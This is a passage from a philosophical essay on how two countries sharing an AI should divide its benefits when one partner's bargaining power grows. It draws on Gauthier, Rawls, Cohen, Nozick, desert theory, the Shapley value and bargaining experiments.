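In the diversion case, A used capacity that the agreement had assigned to B. B could have used it if A had not interfered, and A would have had nothing to divert without B's share. Because A gained at B's expense, the proviso excludes the resulting power from A's endowment. If the whole rise from 20 to 90 came from diversion, the baseline returns to (20, 20).

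This verdict depends on when A's imagined absence begins. Suppose the diversion reduced B's benefit from 50 to 35. B still had more than the 20 it would have had if A had never existed. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, identify this problem in Gauthier's test. If the comparison is with a world in which the other party never existed, a parent could treat a child very badly without worsening the child's situation, because the child would not otherwise have been born. The proviso rules out the diversion only if A's imagined absence begins after the agreement gave B its claim to the AI's time.

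A diverter might also say that some other host would have taken even more. Hubin and Lambeth point out that Gauthier's wording allows this excuse, because a slave owner passes the test if an even crueller one would otherwise have owned the same slaves. They regard this as a defect in the wording, and B would surely agree.

Compensation creates a further loophole in Gauthier's proviso. Someone may use the fruits of another's labour after paying enough to spare the other a net loss, even if a willing seller would demand more. If the diverted time was worth 10 to B and 40 to A, A could pay 10 and keep the remaining 30. B's best answer is that the contract gave B an exclusive claim to its time on the AI, so A should have bought that time at a price B accepted.

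The lucky fit, the hard work and the risk are different, because in none of them did A take anything from B. Country B had no chemical industry, left its capacity idle, or declined the power grid. Even so, B could draw on an argument of Torek's if the AI's capacity was scarce. He argues that a farmer's crop is a product of fertile land as well as labour, and that on Gauthier's own principle, someone forced onto poorer soil by the farmer's use of that land may take enough of the crop to make up the loss. B could make a similar claim if A's heavy use of the AI had crowded it out, but not for capacity it chose to leave unused.

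### Whose gains are they?

A did nothing wrong, but that does not settle whether the extra 70 belongs in its endowment. A gained this bargaining power by cooperating with B, and Gauthier's theory allows two accounts of such gains.

On one account, A's gains from the shared AI belong to A. Lehning describes the proviso as a guarantee that at each stage people keep as much as they could expect from the stage before. If A used its own share of the AI without taking B's, what A built is now part of its endowment, and the next bargain starts from 90.

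Gauthier (1988) gives an example of this in *Moral Artifice*. Mabel and Abel pool their savings because a larger fund earns a better rate of interest, and each reinvests what the fund pays. His figures imply that she began with about $600 and he with about $400. Once Mabel has $700 she can earn the full 10% alone, so Abel has to bargain with her again to keep the fund going. Under Gauthier's rule, Mabel has about $1,238 after seven years and Abel $710. If each had earned 10% throughout, she would have had $1,169 and he $779. The joint fund thus helped Mabel reach the point where she no longer needed Abel, and Gauthier lets her new independence strengthen her claim against him. However, he is answering a critic who thought his rule treated large investors too harshly, and he does not argue that gains from cooperation ought to count in general.

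On the other account, the gains remain part of the joint surplus. Viminitz describes Gauthier's baseline as what would have happened if the negotiators had never met. If A had never met B, there would be no shared AI and A would have about 20. Everything A has beyond that came from cooperating, including the ability to stop cooperating, so the baseline is (20, 20) and each side gets 100.

| How A gained its power | If the gains belong to A | If the gains remain joint |
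|---|---|---|
| Lucky fit | A 135, B 65 | A 100, B 100 |
| Hard work | A 135, B 65 | A 100, B 100 |
| Risk | A 135, B 65 | A 100, B 100 |
| Diversion | A 100, B 100 | A 100, B 100 |

The table leaves out any compensation the diverter owes. It also assumes that A would have made no progress without the AI, though a hard-working country probably would have made some. If A's reorganized hospitals and factories would have raised its value to 40 without B's help, the baseline becomes (40, 20), and A receives 110 even when the gains from cooperation remain joint. Nobody can observe what A would have done if it had never met B, so the partners could argue about A's baseline for a long time.

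Gauthier designed his initial position for people about to enter society, and it does not establish where one round of cooperation between long-standing partners ends and the next begins. The terms of the partners' first agreement may help. Mabel and Abel each owned the interest they received, so when Mabel reinvested hers she was using her own money. If A and B likewise agreed that each would have equal access to the AI and keep whatever they gained by using it, A's claim to the gains is strong. If they agreed to pool what the AI achieved, A's improved position looks more like a product of the partnership that A happens to hold.

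### A deal that can survive

B may be unwise to insist on 100 even if it wins the argument about the baseline. At 100 each, A would lose only 10 by leaving, while B would lose 80. A small miscalculation by A's government, or another year of rapid growth, could end the partnership. At 135 and 65, each side would lose 45. An equal split of the surplus over present alternatives always gives both parties the same amount to lose, which is the best reason to expect the split to last.

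A smaller concession would also give B some protection. At 115, A would lose 25 by leaving, and B would still have 85. B's interest in a durable deal therefore supports giving A more than 100, but not 135 in particular. The protection might also be temporary. If A's walk-away value later rose to 150, the same formula would give B only 35. Buchanan himself notes that anyone who expects to escape punishment has an economic motive to break an agreement, however favourable its terms.

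These doubts weaken the case for giving A the full 135, but B still has to weigh them against being left alone with 20. Suppose B must choose between a secure 65 and an equal division that may collapse. If the equal division has probability p of lasting, B can expect 100p + 20(1 − p), which exceeds 65 only when p is above 56.25%. A cautious B would want better odds than that. If B puts the chance at 50%, it does better to accept A's terms, even if it believes they are unfair.

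## Rawls's objection to threat advantage

Fear of being left with 20 gives B a reason to sign, whether or not the terms are fair. The philosopher John Rawls held that fair terms must not depend on this kind of fear. He used "threat advantage" to mean the stronger position of a party that would lose less without an agreement.

Rawls first made this objection in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness* (1958) about Braithwaite's two musicians. He objected to Matthew's extra evenings and changed the instruments to show where such a method could lead. In his version, Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke plays, while Luke plays violin sonatas. Rawls reckoned that Braithwaite's method would then let Matthew play as often as he likes. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness", he wrote. He thought Braithwaite's mistake was to start by accepting the parties'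 preferences and positions, whatever they happened to be.

Rawls proposed a different procedure. The members of an existing association (individuals, firms or nations) meet from time to time to hear complaints about their arrangements. Before they hear any, they must agree on the principles for judging all of them. Those principles will also bind them in future circumstances that nobody can foresee, so no member can tailor the principles to its present situation and drop them when that situation changes. Rawls compares the members' caution to that of someone designing an institution in which an enemy will assign him his place.

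His main book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), makes the procedure stricter. The parties now choose principles from an "original position" of equality, in which nobody knows his place in society or his natural abilities. (Experimenters have since tested what people choose under such ignorance, but Rawls's case against threats does not depend on their results.)

Rawls later extended the objection to power that grows slowly. In a passage from *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), cited in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), he requires the conditions of a fair agreement to "eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time within any society". He treats wealth, political power and natural endowments the same way as threats.

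The argument holds that fair terms are those that free and equal partners could accept, so when A asks for 35 units more, it owes B a reason that B could accept as an equal. A can point out that it could now get 90 alone. That may make it wise for B to agree, but it gives B no reason to think that it owes A the extra units. So A's new alternative may not set the terms.

A could reply that it would gladly have given B the extra 35 if the AI had favoured B instead. If A is sincere, it has not tailored its principle to its own case. The power-tracking rule is general, and either partner could propose it. To exclude it, Rawls needs the further claim that equals would not accept the ability to do without each other as a reason for a larger share. This seems right if A diverted the AI's effort, and plausible if A was merely lucky. It is harder to accept if A worked hard for its new strength. Rawls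 would not have made an exception for effort, but his reasons concern desert.

B can also appeal to what Rawls calls the duty of fair play. When several parties restrain themselves under shared rules that they accept as fair, each owes the others the same restraint when its own turn comes, even if that means giving up an advantage that special circumstances would allow it to take. A party may not wait until then to call the rules unjust. B accepted compromises in the AI's aims while the AI was making A stronger. If the partners had agreed to divide what they produced equally, A has benefited from B's restraint and now owes restraint in return, but fair play gives B no such claim if they had agreed to renegotiate from their current strength.

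### How a series of fair deals can go wrong

Rawls had a reason to worry even about power that nobody had seized, because years of dealings without force or fraud can together leave people too unequal for the next deal to be fair. He called the conditions that keep separate dealings fair "background justice." He made society's main institutions responsible for maintaining these conditions, for instance through taxation, because the parties to a single contract cannot do it.

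This can happen through repeated renegotiation. Suppose the project is worth 200 in every round, A's walk-away value starts at 30, and B's stays at 20. In each round, each partner receives its current walk-away value plus half of what remains. A invests its larger share in its own industries, which raises its walk-away value before the next round by half the difference between the two shares.

| Round | A's walk-away value | A receives | B receives |
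|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 105 | 95 |
| 2 | 35 | 107.5 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 42.5 | 111.3 | 88.8 |
| 4 | 53.8 | 116.9 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 125.3 | 74.7 |
| 6 | 95.9 | 138 | 62 |

Neither partner threatens or deceives the other, and they use the same rule each time. But B's share falls by a third, because each deal strengthens A's position in the next one. If they had kept the baseline at (30, 20), A would have received 105 and B 95 in each of the six rounds.

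The drift is not inevitable, because A's lead would stay at 10 if its older advantages wore out as fast as it acquired new ones. Partners who expect to renegotiate often should therefore ask how much of their current shares will turn into bargaining power later.

### Sixty-five is more than fifty

A can still reply that B would have more than under the original agreement. The strength of that reply depends on what we compare B's share with, since 65 is also 35 less than half of today's project.

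Rawls used equal division as his benchmark. As Otsuka explains, Rawls contrasted this with a weaker idea of mutual advantage, which requires only that everyone do better than in their present or expected situation. If luck and history have made holdings very unequal, a deal can meet that requirement and leave most of the inequality in place.

In Otsuka's account, measuring gains from present holdings is objectionable because earlier injustices have given some people more bargaining power. That objection applies to the diverter, but an A that was lucky or worked hard has committed no injustice. In those cases, the argument for the equal benchmark has to rest on the partners' equal standing, which is how Rawls defends it in the *Restatement*.

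Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, go further and treat equal division as the "point of no agreement", which is what each party would have if talks failed. If A and B would each have 100, A could gain nothing by refusing to agree. In fact, without an agreement A would have 90 and B 20. Equal division can be a standard for judging their agreement, but it does not protect B if A leaves.

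### When a larger share for A would help B

Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they bring the greatest possible benefit to the least advantaged. To apply it to A and B, we compare the smaller share under each proposal, which is 100 under B's and 65 under A's. As long as the project is worth exactly 200, any unequal split gives one of them less than 100, so the principle supports 100 each.

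The result changes if a larger share for A makes the project grow. For A to receive 135 and B more than 100, the project would have to be worth more than 235. Suppose A's engineers could improve the AI, but A will put them to work on it only for a larger share. The partners can choose between three arrangements:

| Arrangement | A receives | B receives | Worth of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 | 100 | 200 |
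| Moderate incentive | 150 | 120 | 270 |
| Strong incentive | 190 | 105 | 295 |

The difference principle selects the moderate incentive because that option makes the smaller share largest. A receives 150 because of what its engineers add, not because it could get 90 alone.

The reasoning behind this choice is known as the Pareto argument, which Fisher and McClennen set out in two stages. First, people's initial talents and circumstances are morally arbitrary, so they should begin with equal shares. Second, it would be irrational to keep equal shares if an unequal arrangement would be better for everyone. Many unequal arrangements may meet that condition, and the parties should choose the most equal of those that are Pareto optimal, which here means 150 and 120. Fisher and McClennen describe this as cooperative bargaining in which threat advantage plays no part.

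A might still ask for the strong incentive, since it would give B 105, which is also more than B would get under equal shares. Rawls imagined the parties moving away from equality for as long as both gain, and stopping when neither can gain more without the other losing. Otsuka finds this route arbitrary. Both partners would also gain by moving directly from equal shares to the strong incentive, and moving from there to the moderate incentive would leave A 40 worse off. Mutual gain from an equal start therefore doesn't determine which incentive they should choose.

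Otsuka also discusses a well-known challenge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If the less gifted may offer to cooperate only on terms that give them as much as possible, why may the more gifted not do the same? This challenge does not undermine equal shares of a fixed 200, because the difference principle would also reject B taking as much as it could get. B would then have 110 and A would have the smaller share, 90. But the challenge does apply to the choice between the two incentives.

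Otsuka answers by comparing the complaints the parties could make to each other. Under the strong incentive, B could ask why A should gain still more at B's expense when A would have had more than B anyway. A cannot make the same complaint about the moderate incentive, which still leaves A ahead. A party's complaint is stronger the less it has, the more it would have had under the alternative, and the further it is behind the other party. The answer can therefore vary with the numbers, since B's complaint would be much weaker if the strong incentive left B one unit worse off and gave A another 200.

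One of Otsuka's examples closely resembles the lucky fit. A society can specialize in computing, which rewards mathematical talent, or in an industry that rewards manual skill. If it follows the difference principle in a computing economy, mechanics earn $50,000 and mathematicians $75,000. In an industrial economy that aimed at the highest average income above a minimum, mechanics would earn $100,000 and mathematicians $40,000. The mechanics can therefore complain both that they have less than others and that a different economy would have put them at the top.

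Rawls would not have counted the complaint about the other economy. By "the least advantaged" he meant whoever is worst off under each arrangement, even if they are different people. Otsuka thinks it matters to particular people how they would otherwise have fared, but he still favours the difference principle in this case because the mathematicians at $40,000 would have a stronger complaint overall. B could likewise object that the partners might have built an AI suited to farming and tourism. This objection strengthens B's case against a widening gap, but it does not entitle B to everything it would have gained from such an AI.

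### Cohen's objection to incentives

The exception for incentives gives A a new way to ask for more: it could refuse to let its engineers improve the AI without a larger share, even if they could do the work without it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Rawls was too ready to accept such refusals. In *The Pareto Argument for Inequality*, Cohen (1995) challenges that argument, which he says even people with egalitarian views have often found irresistible.

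As Fisher and McClennen reconstruct Cohen's objection, a second equal arrangement may be possible, in which everyone does better than under the initial equality and the less talented do better than under the unequal arrangement that benefits everyone. In the example, A's engineers would do the same work, the project would be worth 270, and each partner would get 135. If this is possible, A "needs" 150 only because it will not cooperate for 135. Cohen argues that people who began with equal shares because talents are arbitrary have no good reason to give up equality when the talented ask for more.

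This objection makes the incentive payment look similar to threat advantage. A again receives more because of what it would otherwise refuse to do, although it would withhold effort rather than membership.

Cohen criticizes Rawls for leaving labour burdens out of the comparison, meaning both how long people work and how oppressive the work is. If the extra work burdens A by the equivalent of 30 units, then 150 for A and 120 for B leaves them equally well off. If A has to pay its engineers a bonus to take on the work, that bonus is a cost of the project. B should share such burdens and costs, but it has good reason to ask for evidence of them.

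Brian Barry, a political philosopher who developed Rawls's Pareto argument, defended incentives for talented people in a way that Fisher and McClennen adopt. Rawls gives basic liberties priority over the difference principle, and Barry counts free choice of occupation as one of them. A society that wanted talented people to do demanding work for ordinary pay would need some mixture of coercion and moral pressure. On this view, the society may not force them, so it has to offer incentives. This defence gives A a right to refuse the extra work, but it does not show that refusing would be fair to B.

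Fisher and McClennen also argue that an equal arrangement like 135 each cannot be the best available, because some unequal one will always be better for the talented and no worse for anyone else. They do not establish this, and it fails in the example if the project can be worth at most 270. A could then get more than 135 only at B's expense.

### Is a shared AI part of the basic structure?

A can also object that Rawls never meant his principles for contracts. His essay *The Basic Structure as Subject* makes the basic structure of society the first subject of justice. By this he means the way the major institutions fit together into one system, assign fundamental rights and duties, and shape the division of advantages. These institutions include the constitution, the law of property and the organization of the economy. Firms and universities must obey just laws, but they need not divide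 their income by the difference principle. Two companies that share office software may presumably bargain as hard as the law allows.

Rawls sets no such limit in the 1958 paper. He applies his principles to any activity with rules that define positions and duties, and he expressly counts nations and business firms among the participants. But he later gave a good reason for narrowing the principles' scope. A principle that is reasonable for a whole society may be unreasonable for an association within it.

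*On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* defends a broader reading of the later theory, in which contract law is part of the basic structure. Rawls's principles could then help decide what counts as duress, or when one party may demand new terms. They would still not set the price in every contract, so A and B could not derive their shares directly from the difference principle.

Some shared AIs might be part of the basic structure. Rawls started with the basic structure because it deeply affects people's aims and opportunities from the beginning of life. He deliberately left its boundaries vague, but his reason suggests testing whether an AI has effects of this kind. Office software would not, but an AI that planned the hospitals, schools and investment of two countries would, because a child's prospects in either country would depend heavily on how well the AI served that country,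 and no family could easily avoid its influence.

Whether the AI counts as one of the major institutions of society depends on how far it shapes the life prospects of a whole population. Dependence on the AI is not enough, just as a supplier does not become a major institution because a small firm cannot survive without it.

A shared AI may also cross this line over time. When A and B signed their first agreement, their AI may have been a research tool that either country could have done without. By the time A asks to reopen the bargain, the AI may guide much of both economies. Rawls's objection would then be stronger than it was at the start.

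### When the partners are countries

Rawls treated justice between peoples separately from justice within a society, and he applied the difference principle only within a society. So if A and B are states, B cannot simply claim what Rawls would give a fellow citizen. It can still use the narrower objection to threat advantage, provided that the two states set up the project as equals. It can also point out that within a society, taxes and courts may reduce the effects of a hard bargain. No authority above A and B will do this, so any protection against the drift in the six-round example has to come from their own agreement.

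Equal division is also less simple when the parties are countries. A and B are of similar size in the running example, but if A had 80 million people and B had 20 million, giving each country 100 units would give each person in B four times as much as each person in A. Equal shares per head would give A 160 and B 40. A would then have a good claim to more than 135, but that claim would rest on its population rather than on what it could get alone.

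### Why should the stronger party agree?

De Jasay (1996), a critic of egalitarian theories, doubts that people with advantages have any reason to accept this reasoning. He argues in *Justice as Something Else* that the strong and successful cannot plausibly want rules that will predictably work against them. Rawls has them set their advantages aside as morally arbitrary. But this may not persuade someone who has not yet accepted any moral rules, and de Jasay does not see why the arbitrariness of a fact should oblige anyone to ignore it.

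He also suspects that such theories are circular. He complains that Rawls's successors build equal bargaining power into the starting conditions and then present an equal outcome as a discovery. On his own view, unequal power is unjust only if unjust acts produced it. This view would count against the diverter, but it would let A use power that came from luck, hard work or taking a risk, as long as A kept its existing contracts.

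Rawls can admit that equality is one of his premises, since he does not claim to derive it from self-interest alone. He likens having a morality to having made a firm commitment in advance, and adds that we might suspect a man of having no morality at all if his moral judgements always coincided with his interests. His argument is therefore useful to an A that wants to know what fairness to B requires. De Jasay is right that it will not persuade an A that only wants to come out ahead, but that does not show that its conclusion is false.

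De Jasay's approach may even help B. He bases rights on agreements that people have actually made, so if the contract promised each partner half and gave A no right to reopen it, B could refuse to renegotiate.

### Mutual advantage or impartiality

Barry contrasted the mutual-advantage view, on which A complies because A benefits, with justice as impartiality. On the second view, nobody could reasonably reject the terms, and people comply because they want to be able to justify their conduct to others.

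Rawls wanted a position between mutual advantage and impartiality. According to Cohen, he endorsed "fair reciprocity", which the philosopher Allan Gibbard had sketched. For Rawls this means that everyone should gain from cooperating, with gains measured from equal division rather than from present holdings. Cohen doubts that this position is distinct, because he thinks that anyone who tries to justify it has to choose between mutual advantage and impartiality.

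The example supports his doubt when A's walk-away value is high. If A could get 130 alone, mutual advantage requires giving A at least that much, so the terms again depend on A's power. Impartiality may require A to stay for 100 even though it would do better alone.

The difference principle does not resolve this. If A will certainly leave unless it gets 130, B gets 70 if A stays and 20 if A leaves, so the principle favours giving A 130. If A is willing to stay for 100, the principle favours 100 each. Anyone applying it must therefore decide whether to treat A's readiness to leave as a fixed fact, like the amount of work the AI can do, or as a choice that A must justify to B. The problem does not arise when A can get only 90 alone, because A then does better by staying for 100.

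## Whether a principal deserves the power the shared AI gave it

A country that spent years retraining its civil servants may not care what equals would accept, because it thinks it has earned its 90. Many people would sympathize, because they see strength that someone worked for differently from strength that someone stole or got by luck. How much this helps A depends on what A deserves, and for what.

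### The parts of a desert claim

Philosophers use the noun "desert" for what someone deserves. Joel Feinberg, whose *Doing and Deserving* (1970) shaped the modern discussion, divided desert claims into three parts, which are who deserves something, what they deserve, and on what basis. In one of his examples, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student deserves a high grade because of what she has written. The basis can also be suffering rather than achievement, as in an older entry's example of the innocent victims of September 11, who deserve compensation.

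The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the three-part view of desert as widely held, but Napoletano (2022), in *Desert Is a Dyadic Relation*, calls it a basic error and argues that desert links only two things. The dispute makes little difference to A, because on either view A has to tell B why A deserves more.

Feinberg also required the basis for deserving something to be a fact about the person who deserves it. He imagined a teacher who considers raising a student's grade because a lower one would break the heart of the student's neurotic mother. Her feelings may be a reason to raise the grade, but they can't make the student deserve a higher grade. Similarly, B may have an excellent reason to pay A more so that A will not leave, even if A deserves none of the extra money.

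Desert differs from entitlement, which depends on an institution's rules. If the fastest runner in a race pulls a muscle ten metres from the line, she deserves to win, but whoever finishes first is entitled to the medal. If the partners' contract gave a larger share to whichever country made better use of the AI, A would be entitled to that share. Without such a clause, A has to argue that it deserves more.

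### Nozick's historical view

Robert Nozick used "entitlement" in a different sense, which does not depend on an institution's rules. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to what they first acquired justly, what they received in a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, and what they are owed to repair a past injustice. Whether someone is entitled to a holding therefore depends only on its history. In one of his examples, basketball fans each gladly pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season far richer than anyone else. Nozick thinks Chamberlain may keep the money whether or not he deserves his talent.

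On this view, an A that was lucky is as entitled to its new factories as one that worked hard or took a risk, because in all three histories it used its own share of the AI within the agreed rules. The diverter has to make amends because it used capacity that belonged to B.

Under Nozick's theory, A may ask for 135 and keep it if B freely agrees, but B may equally refuse to sign for less than 100, since its part in the project is its own. Prior ownership, including even a good title to A's factories, therefore doesn't settle which of the possible agreements they should make. An argument for 135 in particular needs some further basis, and desert is an obvious candidate.

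### Effort and contribution

People who argue about pay usually appeal to effort (how hard someone worked and what they gave up) or to contribution (how much value they added).

The hard-working A can appeal to both effort and contribution. It put in years of work, and without that work its hospitals and factories would be no better than before. The lucky A made no special effort, and its appeal to contribution is not very convincing. Its chemical industry was necessary for the gain, but A built that industry long before the AI existed and for other reasons.

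The A that rebuilt its power grid also worked for its success. It did something for B as well, which neither of them may have noticed at the time: it showed that the design works. B can now consider copying the grid without gambling on it, so A deserves some credit for whatever B saves. (Whether A may also keep the winnings of its gamble is a question about luck.)

Nobody deserves a reward for effort spent on taking what belongs to someone else, so A's effort can count only if A was free to do what it was doing. The diverter's officials therefore deserve no reward for their effort, even if they worked harder than anyone. They also added little, because they moved the AI's work from B's problems to A's, and part of A's gain is B's loss.

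The two bases can conflict. Suppose B retrains its officials just as energetically, but the AI is poor at planning for farms and hotels. B's walk-away value stays at 20 while A's rises to 90. Judged by effort, the two countries deserve the same. A can claim more only by pointing to its results, which depend a good deal on what the AI happened to be good at.

### Rawls's denial and the replies to it

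In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls rejected both talent and effort as grounds for deserving more. He argued that nobody deserves their native abilities or their starting place in society, and that people cannot claim full credit even for the character that makes them work hard, because it depends largely on a fortunate family and upbringing. Something similar is true of countries. A's civil servants trained in schools that earlier generations paid for, and a government that can reorganize its hospitals has usually inherited an administration that obeys it.

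Rawls held that once a just set of rules offers a reward for certain conduct, people who act accordingly have a legitimate expectation of receiving it. He denied only that people deserve particular shares before there are rules, shares that the rules would then have to match. So A may claim a bonus for using the AI well if the partners' agreement offered one, but otherwise A's hard work alone gives it no claim on B.

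Nozick replied that a person can deserve something without deserving everything that made it possible. A violinist who practises for years may deserve her applause even though she did nothing to deserve her hands. If a person could deserve something only by deserving everything that made it possible, nobody could deserve anything, and most people would rather give up that requirement than accept that conclusion.

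David Miller's *Principles of Social Justice* (1999) contains a fuller defence. Miller holds that people use desert to criticize institutions, so desert can't simply be whatever the institutions reward. If a music competition's published rules give the prize to the organizer's nephew, he is entitled to it, but the audience can still say that somebody else deserved it.

Miller also answers the worry about luck by distinguishing luck in a performance from luck in the circumstances that allow someone to perform. A poor archer whose arrows happen to hit the gold does not deserve the trophy, because the luck was in the performance itself. A scientist who happened to find a job in a good laboratory was lucky in her circumstances, but she can still deserve credit for her discoveries. Miller thinks circumstances lie behind everything people do, and that they reduce desert only when they clearly affect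 how much one person achieves compared with another.

The hard-working A does well on this test. It was fortunate to have the AI, but so was B, which had the same access and instructions. The lucky A did nothing that luck could have helped or spoiled. The A that took the risk is a harder case. It deserves credit for a good decision if its engineers studied the untested grid and correctly judged that it would work, but it resembles the archer if they approved the design without understanding it.

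Serena Olsaretti sets a stricter condition in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), arguing that desert can justify inequalities only if people had a fair opportunity to become more or less deserving. B had the same access to the AI as A, but perhaps not the same opportunity to use it. If B left the capacity idle because it had few trained engineers and could not have hired or trained more, some of A's lead reflects the countries' starting points. If B had the engineers but did not make the effort, its complaint about A's lead is weak.

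Rawls's argument is most persuasive against anyone who wants to match a whole society's incomes to people's moral worth, since nobody can separate effort from upbringing on that scale. A and B have an easier task. They only have to compare what each did with the same machine over the same few years, and when their opportunities were roughly equal, it seems reasonable to say that the one that worked deserves something the other does not. (Rawls's point about character would also seem to excuse the diverter, whose officials did not choose their upbringing either. He resisted this extension and held that punishment and economic shares have different purposes.)

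### Credit for good work and power from leaving

A wants an extra 35 from B because it can now leave and live on 90 units. Even if A deserves credit for using the AI well, deserving that credit is different from deserving the extra units.

In a hypothetical village that owns a water pump in common, one villager works to learn how to maintain it, and she deserves thanks and proper pay for her hours. Over the years she becomes so skilled that a nearby town would hire her, and nobody else in the village can repair the pump. During a drought she asks for double pay. The villagers will probably agree, but they would also have agreed if she had become irreplaceable because the only other mechanic died. She gained this power through her effort, but the villagers aren't paying the extra money for that effort.

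When the surplus is split equally, A gains as much from a fall in B's walk-away value as from an equal rise in its own. If a flood in B's farmland reduces B's walk-away value from 20 to 0, A gains 10 units without doing anything. A's bargaining power therefore depends partly on facts about B, and by Feinberg's rule those facts can't be the basis of what A deserves.

A needs a further premise to show that deserving credit means deserving the 35 units, because someone can deserve a thing without deserving everything it enables them to get. A person who spends a well-earned wage on a lottery ticket, for example, is entitled to the jackpot but hardly deserves it.

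The partners could also have agreed in advance that a country which improves its alternatives may bargain from them. The contract would then entitle A to do so, and its years of hard work would be irrelevant, because A could rely on the same clause if it had merely been lucky.

A more promising premise is that the walk-away value measures what each partner puts in. By staying another year, A gives up the 90 it could have had alone, and B gives up 20. One might therefore say that A contributes 90 and B 20, and that each deserves its contribution back plus half of what they create beyond the two contributions. A receives 135, this time for a reason connected to what A did.

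This argument holds only if two conditions are met. First, the resources that would earn A its 90 must go into the joint project. If A's factories would run the same way and for A's sole benefit whether or not it stayed, A gives up very little by staying. Second, the 90 must be A's own doing, or A would be claiming credit for someone else's work.

B could instead reward A's work directly. Suppose both countries accept that 40 of the project's 200 units come from the methods A developed. They could give A those 40 and divide the other 160 equally, so A would get 120 and B would get 80. A would receive the same reward even if it had no alternative to the partnership, because the reward is for its work.

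### Who produced the extra 70?

A's walk-away value rose from 20 to 90 because the AI existed and A used it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the value would have stayed at 20 if the AI had not existed or if A had not used it.

The Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could be added, credits A's use and the AI with 35 each. Whichever comes first adds nothing, and the other then adds 70.

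One way to apply this is to count only A's own 35 in its baseline. A then starts from 55 and B from 20, the surplus is 125, and an equal split gives A 117.5 and B 82.5. Another way is to credit B with the other 35, since A could not have had the AI without B. Both countries then start from 55, and each receives 100.

The second method applies the Shapley value to the two countries rather than to the AI and its use. Both countries are necessary for the gain, so each gets 35. A could object that this treats its two contributions as one, since it both helped to build the AI and put it to use. If we count three contributions (A's use, A's part in the building and B's part in the building), each is necessary and gets a third of the 70, so A receives about 47 and B about 23.

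| How the partners credit the 70 | A's baseline | B's baseline | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it to A | 90 | 20 | 135 | 65 |
| 35 to A's use, with the AI's 35 left out | 55 | 20 | 117.5 | 82.5 |
| 35 to A's use, with the AI's 35 shared equally | 72.5 | 37.5 | 117.5 | 82.5 |
| A third to each of three contributions | 66.7 | 43.3 | 111.7 | 88.3 |
| 35 to each country | 55 | 55 | 100 | 100 |

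The second and third rows show the same split because adding the same amount to both baselines doesn't change it. Leaving out the AI's 35 therefore gives the same result as treating it as common property.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other division satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that contributors who always add the same amount receive the same credit. But the proof takes the list of contributors as given, and A and B disagree about that list. More data on how the AI works would not help them, because every row of the table is compatible with the same causal facts.

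Markets do not settle such questions either. A passage quoted in *Personality and Bargaining Power* describes partners who complement each other so well that competition can put a price on the team but not on each member. According to the passage, such partners usually divide the product "on ethical grounds or on the basis of 'bargaining power.'" A and B can't rely on bargaining power here, because they are trying to find out how much of A's should count.

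They are left with moral arguments, including one about payment. A can argue that the 50 units B received under the first agreement already rewarded it for helping to build the AI, just as a violin maker who sold an instrument at a fair price has no claim on the concert fees. B can answer that it is a co-owner rather than a supplier, more like a composer who expects royalties each time someone performs the piece. The terms of the first agreement may again determine which comparison fits.

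A second argument is that only some kinds of contribution deserve a reward. The Shapley value measures only whether something was needed. The diverter's gain required both its interference and the AI, so the calculation credits the diverter with 35, just as it credits the hard worker. Few people would say the diverter deserves this. The partners therefore have to decide which kinds of contribution can earn a reward before they use the calculation.

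If A worked hard to use the AI well, a split of 117.5 and 82.5 seems easier to defend than either country's original proposal. It credits A for that work without giving either country sole credit for something both built. If A was just lucky, it can make the same calculation but has less right to rely on it, because it benefited from the AI mainly by already having a chemical industry.

### How people bargain with power they have earned

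Economists have studied whether people treat earned bargaining power differently from unearned power, usually by paying students to divide small sums of money. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, recruited 176 people at the University of Aberdeen and gave each pair £10 to divide. If the two could not agree, each received a walk-away payoff based on their performance in a task. They had five minutes to turn strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15 pence to their payoff. One member of each pair had shorter strings to encode, and nobody told either of them about the difference. The payoffs they "earned" therefore depended partly on luck, as A's bargaining power may.

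In half of the sessions, both people made a single demand at the same time, and each received their walk-away payoff if the demands added up to more than £10. In the other half, they had about two minutes to exchange offers. Under the usual bargaining rules, the gap between the two shares should equal the gap between the two walk-away payoffs in both formats. Anbarci and Feltovich estimated how strongly shares responded to walk-away payoffs among pairs that agreed, as a percentage of the predicted response.

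| | Simultaneous demands | Exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither could get more than half by walking away | 25% | 68% |
| One could get more than half by walking away | 72% | 87% |

People thus used their power less than theory predicts, except perhaps in the last case, where a full response is within the statistical uncertainty. The attraction of an equal split explains much of the difference. Between 42% and 54% of agreements were equal splits when neither person could get more than half alone, compared with between 5% and 8% when one of them could.

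A's 90 is less than half of 200, so the upper row applies. If A and B behaved like the people who exchanged offers, A would get about 124 instead of 135. If they behaved like those who made simultaneous demands, A would get about 109. These are rough conversions from a game in which people bargained over £10. B most needs the habit of splitting equally when A could get more than 100 alone, but the lower row shows that the habit largely disappears in that case.

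In an earlier experiment, from 2013, Anbarci and Feltovich assigned walk-away payoffs at random instead of having people work for them. They found about 40% of the predicted response with simultaneous demands and 60% with offers. Those figures are not very different from the ones for earned payoffs, but the two experiments differed in other ways, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly.

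Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, compared earned and unearned bargaining power within one experiment. In one group, a task determined people's walk-away payoffs. A second group did the same task but received random walk-away payoffs, and a third had no task. People responded more to differences in walk-away payoffs when they had earned them. Doing an irrelevant task also often increased the response a little, though usually not by a statistically significant amount. Anbarci and Feltovich describe the effect of earning in an earlier version of the experiment as "small but significant". This supports the idea that people see earned power as more legitimate, but the effect seems much smaller than a philosopher of desert would expect.

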